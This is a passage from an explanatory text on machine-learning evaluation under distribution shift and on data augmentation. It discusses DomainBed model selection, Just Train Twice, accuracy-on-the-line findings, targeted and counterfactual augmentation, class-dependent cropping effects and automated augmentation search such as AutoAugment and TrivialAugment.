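The tester can write a sentence with gaps and a list of words for each gap, and the software combines them into hundreds of examples. This automates most of the typing, but people still decide which capabilities matter and what the model should do in each test. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it. A team that had already tested its commercial model extensively also found new bugs with CheckList.

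A failed test proves that the model breaks the contract, but a passed test only means that these particular examples revealed no violation.

### Choosing a model for an unseen environment

Sometimes an engineer has data from several environments, such as four hospitals, and needs a model for a fifth. Researchers call this problem domain generalisation and have invented many training methods for it. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports that papers on these methods chose their settings in different ways, and that some didn't explain how. Some researchers might therefore have tuned their methods on the test data.

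Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a testbed called DomainBed to compare the methods fairly. They ran ERM and eight specialised methods on seven image datasets, holding out one environment at a time for testing. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They then chose the settings using three different rules.

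The first rule sets aside a fifth of the examples from each training environment and chooses the model with the highest accuracy on the pooled examples. The second leaves out one training environment at a time, trains on the others and tests on the one left out. It then chooses the settings with the best average accuracy and retrains on all the training environments. The third uses validation examples from the hidden test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call it an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to compare methods, because in practice nobody has these examples.

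| Selection rule | What it assumes about the new environment | ERM, average accuracy | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled examples from the training environments | It resembles them | 67.0% | 67.2% |
| Leave one training environment out | It comes from the same wider family of environments | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| Examples from the test environment (oracle) | Nothing, because the rule uses its data | 68.9% | 69.4% |

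None of the specialised methods beat ERM by more than one point on average under any rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that their version of ERM did well because they used a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning. They add that other methods might still improve on ERM with the same advantages.

The selection rule sometimes mattered far more than the training method. One of the datasets, Colored MNIST, has two categories of coloured handwritten digits, and the relation between colour and category depends on the environment. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features with the same relation to the label in every environment, scored 51.8% under the first rule, 36.3% under the second and 70.2% with the oracle. ERM scored 52.0%, 34.2% and 58.5%. Random guessing would score about 50%. So IRM could produce a much better model than ERM, but neither of the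 rules available in practice would have selected it.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalisation method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. They argue that choosing settings is itself a learning problem, which requires assumptions about how the new environment relates to the training environments. Someone who publishes a training method without a selection rule leaves the user to make those assumptions. They can't be tested in advance, because the data that could refute them come from the new environment.

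Later researchers have mostly accepted the comparison while criticising details. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) objects that DomainBed's protocol doesn't account for pretrained networks, which may already contain information about the supposedly unseen environment. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits DomainBed with showing that most of the earlier reported gains came from inconsistent evaluation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves doubted datasets that require a network trained on photographs to recognise cartoons, since anyone who wanted a cartoon classifier would label some cartoons.

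### Just Train Twice

A method that trains without group labels can still depend on them in validation. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) tests such a method on datasets that include Waterbirds and CelebA. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the birds appear against a matching background. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair, which is correlated with gender. Ordinary models do badly on the rare combinations. Waterbirds on land, for example, make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set.

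The method, JTT for short, works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary model, but stop after T passes through the data, before it can memorise the unusual examples.
2. Collect all the training examples that this model gets wrong into an error set E.
3. Train a second model in which every example in E counts λ times. If ℓ is the loss on one example, the second model minimises λ × (sum of ℓ over E) + (sum of ℓ over all other examples).
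4. Repeat this with other values of T, λ and the usual training settings, and keep the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels.

The first three steps use no group labels. They work because a briefly trained model tends to learn the background rule, so the examples it gets wrong are often birds on the wrong background. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. This group made up 1.2% of the training set and 19.1% of the error set. When Liu and colleagues replaced each example in the error set with another from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. So JTT works mainly by changing how much each group counts, much like the reweighting in the bird example.

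To see how much the fourth step contributed, Liu and colleagues tuned the settings for average validation accuracy instead, which requires no group labels. They did the same for two other methods that train without group labels. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and emphasises the examples that the biased model fits poorly. CVaR DRO focuses on the examples with the highest loss at each training step. The table gives the worst-group accuracy on the test set.

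| Method | Waterbirds, tuned with group labels | Waterbirds, tuned without | CelebA, tuned with group labels | CelebA, tuned without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |

Ordinary training (ERM) reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA when its settings were tuned with group labels. JTT tuned without those labels did worse on both datasets.

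This is probably because JTT's best settings lower average accuracy. On Waterbirds, JTT averaged 93.3% and ERM 97.3%. JTT with λ = 1 is the same as ERM, so an engineer who tunes for average accuracy will move back towards ordinary training. Liu and colleagues report that such tuning typically led to longer training and weaker regularisation (limits that keep a network from fitting its data too closely).

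Labelling a validation set takes much less work than labelling the training data, and JTT did about as well with a tenth of the original validation set. But as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, someone still has to know about the spurious correlation and define the groups. Researchers have since tried to infer the groups automatically. For example, *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) uses no group labels at any stage and raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true labels are available.

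### Is in-distribution accuracy enough?

Most of this effort would be unnecessary if the models with the best ordinary validation scores also did best elsewhere. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that they often do. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on in-distribution data against its accuracy on shifted data. After they rescaled both axes with the probit function (Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function), the points often lay close to a straight line. A linear fit explained 99.5% of the variation between models on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10, and 98.4% on satellite images from later years than the training images.

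The models were usually less accurate on the shifted data, but they ranked in nearly the same order as on the ordinary data. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data only moved it along the line relating the two accuracies. An engineer facing one of these shifts could therefore choose the model with the highest accuracy on ordinary data.

Miller and colleagues also give a simple theory of why this might happen. Suppose the inputs in two categories form clouds of points in d dimensions, centred on μ and −μ, with spread σ. A linear classifier that looks along a direction θ of length 1 has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/σ). Now suppose conditions change, so that μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the spread becomes γσ. Then:

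Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + β(θ·Δ)/(γσ)

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. The last term is therefore close to zero, and all the classifiers lie near one line with slope α/γ. If the slope is 0.7, a model with 95% accuracy falls to 87.5% and one with 90% falls to 81.5%, so the better model stays ahead.

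The argument depends on the shift being unrelated to the features that the classifiers use. If the shift changes backgrounds and only one classifier relies on them, the last term is large and negative for that classifier alone.

Miller and colleagues found exceptions themselves. On Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting tumours in tissue samples, models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals had accuracies from about 50% to 95% on a new hospital. Strong data augmentation reduced this variation considerably but did not remove it.

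Even where the line holds, it is little help in choosing between models with equal validation scores. The 50 ResNet-50 models that D'Amour and colleagues trained had nearly the same in-distribution accuracy, so the line would have predicted nearly the same accuracy on damaged photographs for all of them. Miller and colleagues compared models whose in-distribution accuracy varied far more. Both findings can be true, because even when there is a strong trend across thousands of models, those with similar in-distribution accuracy can still differ in out-of-distribution accuracy.

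### Evidence that the order can reverse

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that models that perform better in-distribution sometimes perform worse on other data. They retrained only the last layer of ten networks that others had trained on Camelyon17, using ten random seeds for each network and between one and ten passes through the data. In nearly every network, further passes tended to raise accuracy slightly on the training hospitals and lower it on a hospital not used in training.

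In-distribution accuracy varied little, so they also trained sets of 24 classifiers with an extra penalty for relying on the same features. These covered a wider range and made the pattern clearer. In-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the new hospital rose together up to a point. Beyond that point, in-distribution accuracy could rise further only if accuracy on the new hospital fell.

They believe earlier researchers' choice of models hid this. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one plot, the downward trends disappeared and the points formed a vertical line. Researchers who follow the first DomainBed rule have a similar problem. They discard every model with a lower in-distribution score before checking its performance elsewhere, so they wouldn't find out if some of those models were the best for the new environment.

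Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns to differing degrees in four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. They do not claim to know how common such patterns are. They advise tracking several measures during development, such as performance in more than one environment, because nobody can tell in advance which pattern a new task will show.

### When each pattern holds

*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states that a spurious correlation has to reverse or become sufficiently weak in new data for accuracy on that data to reveal whether a model relies on spurious features. In the bird example, the background model scores 95% in-distribution and the shape model 93%. If 97% of photographs in a new city have the usual backgrounds, the background model still scores higher. If 80% do, its accuracy drops to 80% and the shape model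 scores higher. The shape model can therefore score higher without the correlation reversing, as long as the share of usual backgrounds falls below the shape model's accuracy.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular benchmarks don't contain shifts of this kind. A researcher who uses them to test a method for removing spurious features is then likely to find that ERM does just as well, which may partly explain the DomainBed results. The 2026 version lists the few suitable datasets and recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change spurious correlations abruptly.

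Whether such a benchmark is faulty depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to predict how a satellite classifier will perform on next year's images, images from later years are a fair test, and Miller and colleagues' result is good news. But the same images may be a poor test of whether the classifier uses shortcuts that could fail under some other change in the data.

A benchmark can also contain both patterns at once. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each one got right. They then used an algorithm to search for subsets of those examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy were less accurate. The correlation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy was 0.86 on all the chest X-rays from a new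 hospital system but −0.60 on a subset containing 77% of them. For photographs from an unfamiliar wildlife camera, it was 0.89 on the full set and −0.77 on a subset of about 16%. That subset included infrared images and partly hidden bobcats, while the photographs outside it looked more like the training data.

An algorithm that searches for bad subsets will tend to find some, so these results need controls. Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlations on models that they had not used in the search. Random subsets still showed a strong positive correlation, and the examples that models most often got wrong showed almost none, which suggests that the subsets found by the search aren't just collections of hard or mislabelled images. In PACS, a set of drawings and photographs, only about 6% of the examples formed a subset with a clearly inverse correlation. But the final measurements used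 the same images as the search, so they don't establish that new images of the same kind would show the pattern. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the positive correlation "is often" an artefact of pooling different examples, but softened this to "can be" in the conference version.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that mislabelled training data together with many irrelevant features can also be enough to make in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negatively correlated. Models with higher validation accuracy then tend to do worse on out-of-distribution data.

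An engineer with unlabelled examples from the new environment can get some warning when validation accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy there. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when models' in-distribution accuracy predicts their accuracy on shifted data well, the rate at which pairs of models agree in-distribution also predicts their agreement on shifted data, with almost the same linear relationship. When accuracy predicts poorly, so does agreement. Measuring agreement doesn't require labels. However, *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods for predicting performance on shifted data fail on datasets whose subgroups have strong spurious correlations, where an engineer would most need them.

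Engineers don't always have to trade one kind of accuracy for the other. Teney and colleagues note that the best published methods for Camelyon17 are more accurate than all of the models in their own study, on both the training hospitals and the new one. Those methods add knowledge about the task during training, which gives the engineer better models to choose from.

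## What does data augmentation specify?

Data augmentation changes which models training is likely to produce, whereas a validation set can only be used to choose among models that training has already produced. When an engineer adds changed copies of the training examples and keeps their labels, the engineer is claiming that the change doesn't affect the correct answer. For example, someone who mirrors every photograph of a bird and keeps the label "bird" claims that a mirrored bird is still a bird. This claim comes from what the engineer knows about birds, and the training algorithm doesn't check it.

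### The augmented loss

Write x for an input, y for its label and T for a randomly chosen transformation, such as a rotation by a random angle. The claim is that T(x) has the same correct label as x. If ℓ(f(x), y) is the loss on one of the n training examples, augmented training averages it over T as well as over the examples, and minimises

(1/n) × Σ E_T[ℓ(f(T(x)), y)]

where the sum runs over the examples and E_T is the average over the transformations. Nobody has to store all the copies. Each time the algorithm uses an example, it draws a new T and adjusts the model to the transformed version. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, show that these random steps amount to the usual training algorithm applied to the averaged loss.

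They also explain why this can help. The orbit of a photograph is everything the transformations can turn it into, for instance the same photograph at every angle. Let f(X) be any quantity computed from a random example X, and let f̄(X) be its average over the orbit of X. If the claim is exactly true, so that transformed examples are just as common as the originals, then

Var f(X) = Var f̄(X) + E[Var_T f(T(X))]

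The last term cannot be negative, so averaging over the orbit never increases the variance, and it leaves the mean unchanged. An estimate that uses these averages depends less on which examples someone happened to collect.

If the claim is only roughly true, averaging also introduces a bias. In an example adapted from Chen and colleagues, someone wants to estimate the mean θ of a normal distribution with variance 1 from a single observation X, and claims that the distribution is symmetric around zero. The augmented estimate is the average of X and −X, which is always 0, so its squared error is θ². Using X alone gives an expected squared error of 1. Augmentation therefore helps if θ is less than 1 away from zero, even when the claim is false, and hurts if θ is further away.

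This theory covers augmentations such as mirroring, which produce examples like those already in the data. Augmentations against shortcuts deliberately make the data quite unlike the original. In the earlier set of 1,000 photographs, only 10 of the 500 birds were in streets, but the engineer pastes half the birds onto streets to shrink F*, the set of predictors that fit the data equally well.

### Colour and shape

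Suppose every training image shows either a red circle, labelled +1, or a blue square, labelled −1. Let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue, and let s be +1 for a circle and −1 for a square. A simple model calculates the score ac + bs and outputs its sign. The weights a and b determine how much the model relies on colour and on shape. The loss on one image is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the score times the label.

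In these images c and s always equal the label, so m = a + b. Training can raise this sum but cannot determine how it is divided between a and b. Similarly, early case counts in an epidemic determine β − 1/D, but not β or D separately.

Now the engineer recolours each image red or blue at random and keeps the label. Colour matches the label half the time, so m is b + a for half of the images and b − a for the rest. Because the loss curve bends upwards, the average loss at these two points is higher than the loss at b, unless a is zero. The best weight for colour is therefore zero, whatever b is.

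| Weight on colour (a) | Weight on shape (b) | Loss before recolouring | Loss after recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.018 | 2.018 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.018 | 0.356 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The engineer could have used the same training images for a model that recognises colours, but recolouring them would then ruin the model. It would learn to go by shape and classify a blue circle as red. Ordinary validation wouldn't reveal the mistake, because every red object in the validation set is also a circle. If the shapes had varied in the training images, so that only colour predicted the label, recolouring would have left the model nothing to learn from.

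Data augmentation also specifies the range over which a transformation preserves the label. A handwritten 6 tilted by 15 degrees is still a 6, but rotating it by 180 degrees turns it into a 9. If the two digits are exact rotations of each other, a network trained on all rotations receives identical images with different labels and can do no better than chance at telling them apart. With ten equally common digits, its accuracy could not exceed 90% even if it classified the other eight perfectly.

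Augmentation specifies even more when there are no labels. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) describes methods that make several random views of each picture, for example by cropping it and distorting its colours, and train a network to represent them similarly. Some early versions treated every picture as its own class. The choice of augmentations largely determines which differences the network ignores, and a network trained to ignore colour may be a poor starting point for a task that depends on colour.

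### Choosing what to randomise

Real backgrounds are harder to handle than the colour of a circle, because they can contain both useful and misleading information. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, studied wildlife photographs from 243 automatic cameras. The number of trees behind an animal is an accident of where someone put the camera. But the habitat helps identify the animal, since a camera in a Guatemalan forest will not photograph a wild African elephant. This information is most useful when the animal is blurred or half hidden.

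They distinguish three kinds of augmentation. Generic augmentations, such as mirroring, change things that vary in much the same way in every environment. Domain-invariant augmentations try to randomise everything that differs between environments, including habitat. Targeted augmentations randomise only the misleading differences and keep the useful ones. They chose one for each of three datasets:

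- For the wildlife photographs, they cut out each animal and pasted it onto another background, but only one from a camera that had also photographed that species. This changes the trees and roughly preserves the habitat.
- For the tissue samples in Camelyon17, they varied the colour of the stain, because hospitals' slides differ in colour. They left the shapes of the cells alone, since these are related to the stage of the cancer. Earlier researchers in pathology had developed this augmentation.
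- For recordings of bird calls from nine microphones, they pasted each call onto another recording from the same region and varied the result to imitate different microphone settings. Background sounds such as insect calls can identify the region, and so help to identify the bird.

This required outlines of the animals, the position of each call in its recording, and the region where each microphone stood, not just a general idea of what matters.

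The table compares the results in new environments with those of the best of the generic and domain-invariant methods. The score for tissue samples is accuracy. The other two scores are macro F1, which combines missed and false detections and gives each species equal weight.

| Dataset | Best other method | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 33.3% | 36.5% |
| Tissue samples | 75.3% | 90.5% |
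| Bird calls | 31.8% | 37.8% |

To find out how much knowledge of habitat contributed, Gao and colleagues also pasted animals onto backgrounds from any camera, and bird calls onto recordings from any region. The wildlife score fell from 36.5% to 34.7% and the bird-call score from 37.8% to 33.7%, both still well above the scores without augmentation, 30.2% and 27.8%. Preserving the habitat accounted for about 30% of the total gain on the wildlife photographs and about 40% on the bird calls.

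On the microphones used in training, the indiscriminate version scored 76.0% and the targeted one 75.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Ordinary validation would have given no reason to prefer the targeted version, although it scored four points higher on new microphones.

### Why more photographs from the same cameras don't help

Gao and colleagues support these results with an analysis of linear regression. They call the problem underspecified when there are fewer training environments than features that vary between environments, which is a narrower definition than D'Amour and colleagues use. With only a few cameras, some background details will match certain species by coincidence. Only adding cameras can remove these coincidences, because more photographs from the same cameras will contain them too.

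Let D be the number of training environments and p the number of features that vary between them. Let C be the extra error of a model that ignores all these features, compared with the best possible linear model. With unlimited examples from each environment, the expected extra error is:

- at least C × (1 − D/p) without augmentation or with generic augmentation, if D is smaller than p;
- exactly C with domain-invariant augmentation, however many environments there are;
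- at most about (log D)/D, multiplied by a constant, with targeted augmentation, once D is large enough compared with the number of useful features.

Their simulations use 5 useful features and 500 misleading ones. With 50 environments, the first formula gives at least 0.90C, so a model without augmentation gains little from the habitat information. With targeted augmentation, the model only has to learn the 5 useful features, so 50 environments may be enough for it to do much better.

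Generic augmentation did help in simulations with few examples, because it kept the model from memorising them. Chen and colleagues' variance formula describes this kind of benefit. The simulation result also fits the experiments on real data, where some generic augmentations improved results in new environments, though by less than the targeted ones.

### Do larger models still need this?

Targeted augmentation helped a stronger model less. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and text, its accuracy on tissue samples from a new hospital was already 96.0% without augmentation. Varying the stain raised accuracy to 97.1%, removing more than a quarter of the errors. On the wildlife photographs, targeted augmentation raised the score from 43.5% to 45.5%.

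The benefit may also not show up in the usual test score. *ForAug* (2025) trains image classifiers on controlled compositions of ImageNet images. This raised ImageNet accuracy by up to six points when the other augmentations were weak or moderate. With stronger augmentations, two of the models did not improve on ImageNet, but they still did better after fine-tuning on other tasks.

Researchers have also tried to design augmentations that don't require separate knowledge of each dataset. For example, *D-GAP* (2025) tests a "dataset-agnostic" augmentation on the same wildlife, tissue and bird-call data, and on galaxy images from two telescopes.

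### Editing texts to change the label

The augmentations so far show a model what should not matter, but an engineer can also show it what does by making a small change to an example that alters its correct label. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones, and the reverse, while keeping them coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and three stars to eight.

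The method works without anyone having to list the spurious words in advance, because workers leave those words unchanged when they edit a review. In the original reviews, "horror" tended to occur in negative reviews and "romantic" in positive ones, and simple classifiers relied on both words. A worker who makes a review of a horror film positive has no reason to delete "horror", so after the editing the word occurs about equally often with each label and no longer helps to predict it, just as colour stopped helping after the random recolouring.

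Kaushik and colleagues trained several models on these reviews. The table shows accuracy on original and edited reviews for two of them, BERT and a small recurrent network trained from scratch.

| Training data | Small network, original | Small network, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original reviews | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited reviews | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
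| Both (3,400) | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original reviews | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The small network trained on original reviews did little better than chance on edited ones, and doubling the number of original reviews hardly helped. BERT lost much less accuracy, perhaps because its pretraining data included texts in which the spurious patterns did not hold.

High accuracy on edited reviews is weak evidence by itself, because these models had trained on reviews edited in the same way. The editing also left traces that let BERT tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. Results on other kinds of text are more convincing. BERT was more accurate when trained on the mixed data than on 3,400 original reviews, scoring 85.1% against 80.0% on Amazon reviews, 82.9% against 79.3% on tweets, and 89.4% against 85.3% on Yelp reviews. Most other models also improved.

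Each edited review took about five minutes and cost 65 cents. The whole study, which also included pairs of sentences for judging whether one follows from the other, cost $10,778.

### Edits that miss something

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found a weakness in this method. Suppose a text says that a lady's two children are eating a pizza. The sentence "the two children are eating something" follows from it. An editor who wants a contradiction can change "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If all the editors change the verb, "two" occurs equally often with both labels, and the model learns to ignore numbers. The training data is the same whether a word was left alone because it is irrelevant or because the editor didn't think of changing it.

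In a linear model, a relevant feature that nobody edits provably becomes indistinguishable from a spurious one. If the edited features carry too little information about the label, the model can perform worse than one trained without edits.

To test this on real data, Joshi and He sorted human edits of sentence pairs by type, such as inserting words or changing a number. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type, then compared it with RoBERTa fine-tuned on 1,400 unedited pairs. Training on insertions raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered it from 69.3% to 55.0% on edits that added or removed a negation. With the total number of examples fixed, including more types of edit improved accuracy on a different dataset.

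Editors' habits can also create new spurious features. Adding "not" is an easy way to turn a true statement into a contradiction. In the edited data, sentences with a negation were even more likely to be contradictions than in the originals. Accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6% on a stress test of sentences that contained a negation but were not contradictions.

The advantage of edited data in this task disappeared above roughly 2,000 examples, and it also depended on the model. On the different dataset, BERT did about equally well with edited and ordinary data, while RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, did worse with edited data (70.0% against 73.8%). Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, likewise found no advantage over a similar number of ordinary examples. If an edit takes as long as writing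 a new example, they see no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data, but they still see value in edits that experts design for testing models.

These results are less favourable than those for film reviews, perhaps because the tasks require different edits. A reviewer usually expresses an opinion in many places, so an editor has to change several of them to reverse it. But a single word can be enough to make one sentence contradict another, so an editor can change only one relevant feature.

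*COFFEQA* (2026) describes how the source of such data has moved from people to trained editing models and then to prompted language models. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that training on machine-written edits in several languages generally improved accuracy on human-written ones in one of its tasks. Because the test data were also edits, this doesn't show whether the models would do better on ordinary text from a new source.

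### When the claim is true for most classes but not all

The claim that a change to an image doesn't affect its label can be right for most classes and wrong for a few. Engineers who train image classifiers usually apply random cropping, which cuts out part of a photograph, often as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. In doing so, they claim that the part deserves the same label as the whole. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, varied the size of the smallest permitted crop for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Allowing smaller crops raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on barn spiders from 68% to 46% and on academic gowns from 62% to 40%.

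They prove that if a transformation changes the correct label, a model that fits all the augmented examples perfectly must be wrong on some of them. To see where this happens, they tested six pretrained networks on cropped photographs. The networks still recognised objects in some classes from 8% of the photograph, but for other classes accuracy began to fall when about half was missing.

The damage can carry over to later tasks. When Balestriero and colleagues reused the network to identify plants and animals, cropping during the original training reduced accuracy on one species from 70% to 30%. Such losses can also occur without a false claim about labels. Weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small and involves no claim about photographs, also raised accuracy in some classes and lowered it in others.

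Some of the apparent damage came from the test labels. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024), using improved labels that accept several answers when a photograph shows several objects or fits several categories. The average drop for the 50 classes that lost the most accuracy shrank from five points to one. Accuracy on barn spiders again seemed to fall sharply under the original labels, but it was highest with the strongest cropping when measured with the improved ones.

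The number of classes that lost more than four points fell from 83 to 37, so some of the harm was real. Kirichenko and colleagues looked at which classes the models confused:

| Type of confusion | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar but distinct objects | 53% | Frying pan and wok |
| Objects that often appear together | 21% | Academic gown and mortarboard |
| Nearly identical categories | 16% | "Sunglass" and "sunglasses" |
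| Unrelated objects | 10% | Bath towel and pillow |

Confusing "sunglass" with "sunglasses" is hardly a mistake, but confusing a bath towel with a pillow is.

They attribute the harm to overlap between classes. A small crop of a photograph of a car may show only a wheel, and the algorithm trains the network to label it "car". The network then also labels photographs from the class "wheel" as "car". So augmenting the photographs of cars lowers the accuracy on wheels.

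A newer experiment is consistent with this explanation. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) varied the strength of augmentation in a method that learns without labels. At a moderate strength, 96.4% of the links between examples with overlapping augmented versions joined examples of the same class, and accuracy was 75%. When augmentation was too strong, 87.6% of links joined different classes and accuracy fell to 29%.

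The overlap also explains why Balestriero and colleagues could not protect the classes that cropping harmed by switching it off for those classes alone. Accuracy on them kept falling as the other classes were cropped more strongly. In the car example, this amounts to leaving images of wheels whole while still cropping images of cars. Kirichenko and colleagues instead weakened the cropping for classes the network had begun to predict too often, such as "car". The table compares these policies.

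| Cropping policy | Average, all 1,000 classes | Average, 50 most affected classes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% |
| Mild for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% |
| Off for the harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% |
| Weaker for 50 over-predicted classes | 76.7% | 56.3% |

Weaker cropping for the over-predicted classes recovered almost half of the accuracy that mild cropping would recover, while barely lowering average accuracy. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports another way to narrow the gap between classes, which is to treat training as a two-player game.

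Standard augmentations can also be wrong for a whole field. *Prompt Tuning Vision Language Models with Margin Regularizer for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) tried two strong augmentations, including one that erases part of the picture, on satellite images and skin lesions. They generally did not help, which the paper attributes to the loss of crucial information, but in a few skin images they removed the background and left the lesion. *Are Data Augmentation and Segmentation Always Necessary?* (2026) reports that test accuracy on chest X-rays fell as the researchers added more augmented copies. The study started with only 600 images and used older networks, so the result may not hold for larger datasets or newer models.

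Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second model with milder augmentation and comparing which classes each model wrongly predicts. This can reveal a harmful augmentation even when average accuracy does not, but only if the mistakes show up in the validation images, which they would not in the example of the red circles and blue squares.

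## Can augmentations be chosen automatically?

The augmentations described so far came from people's knowledge of birds, cells or film reviews. Researchers have tried to replace this knowledge with a search. They list many possible changes to an image, train models with different combinations, and keep the combination with the best validation score.

### Searching for a policy

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018), in *AutoAugment*, searched for what they call a policy, which consists of five pairs of operations, such as shearing an image and then inverting its colours. Each operation has a strength and a probability of use. With 16 operations to choose from, there are about 2.9 × 10³² possible policies. The search works as follows:

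1. A small controller network proposes a policy.
2. The algorithm trains a small image classifier with this policy and measures its accuracy on a validation set.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the controller to make policies that led to high accuracy more likely.
4. After about 15,000 policies, the researchers combine the best five and use them to train larger models.

On CIFAR-10, the set of tiny photographs, this lowered a standard network's error rate from 3.1% with strong hand-designed augmentation to 2.6%. On ImageNet, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.3% to 77.6%. The two searches took about 5,000 and 15,000 hours on a graphics processor, even though each small classifier trained on only a few thousand images.

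The chosen operations differed sensibly between tasks. Successful policies for photographs of house numbers often inverted the colours, since a digit only has to contrast with its background, while policies for CIFAR-10 almost never did. The best network also did better on a newly collected CIFAR-10 test set, with an error rate of 4.4%, against 7.0% for the best earlier model. But this is a mild shift, and models with better validation scores usually do better under such shifts anyway.

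The same research group soon found a flaw in searching with small classifiers. *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) showed that the best augmentation strength increases with the size of the network and of the training set, so a policy tuned on a small network and a few thousand images is likely to be too weak for the real task. RandAugment draws operations at random from a list of 14 and has only two settings, the number of operations per image and one strength that they all share. An engineer can therefore tune it on the real task by trying a handful of values.

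*TrivialAugment* (Müller and Hutter, 2021) removed the search. It picks one operation at random for each image and applies it at a random strength. The table shows accuracy for a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories, and for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Search compute is given as a multiple of the compute needed to train the final model once.

| Method | What the search chooses | Cost of search | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
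|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | Nothing | 0 | 82.2% | 77.2% |
| AutoAugment | Operations, probabilities and strengths | 40–800 | 82.9% | 77.6% |
| RandAugment | Number of operations and one strength | 4–80 | 83.3% | 77.6% |
| TrivialAugment | Nothing | 0 | 84.3% | 78.1% |

In another comparison on CIFAR-10, Müller and Hutter tried all 90 combinations of RandAugment's settings. The best reached 96.4% accuracy, slightly below the 96.6% that TrivialAugment reached in a single training run.

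Random choice had looked worse in the original AutoAugment experiments, where randomly drawn policies averaged 3.1% error, no better than the hand-designed augmentation. Those policies fixed the strength of each transformation in advance, and Müller and Hutter conclude that varying the strength is very important. They could not find an image classification task on which TrivialAugment failed, but it needed tuning for object detection.

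### What people still supply

All of these methods depend on a person to list the operations and set the range of each. The list and ranges can matter more than the search. When Müller and Hutter gave TrivialAugment the same list and ranges as RandAugment, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 83.5%, close to the 83.1% they measured for RandAugment. Most of TrivialAugment's lead over RandAugment came from wider ranges, such as rotations of up to 135 degrees instead of 30. A longer list can also lower accuracy. Adding flips and blurring to AutoAugment's list reduced TrivialAugment's accuracy on house numbers from 98.0% to 97.6%.

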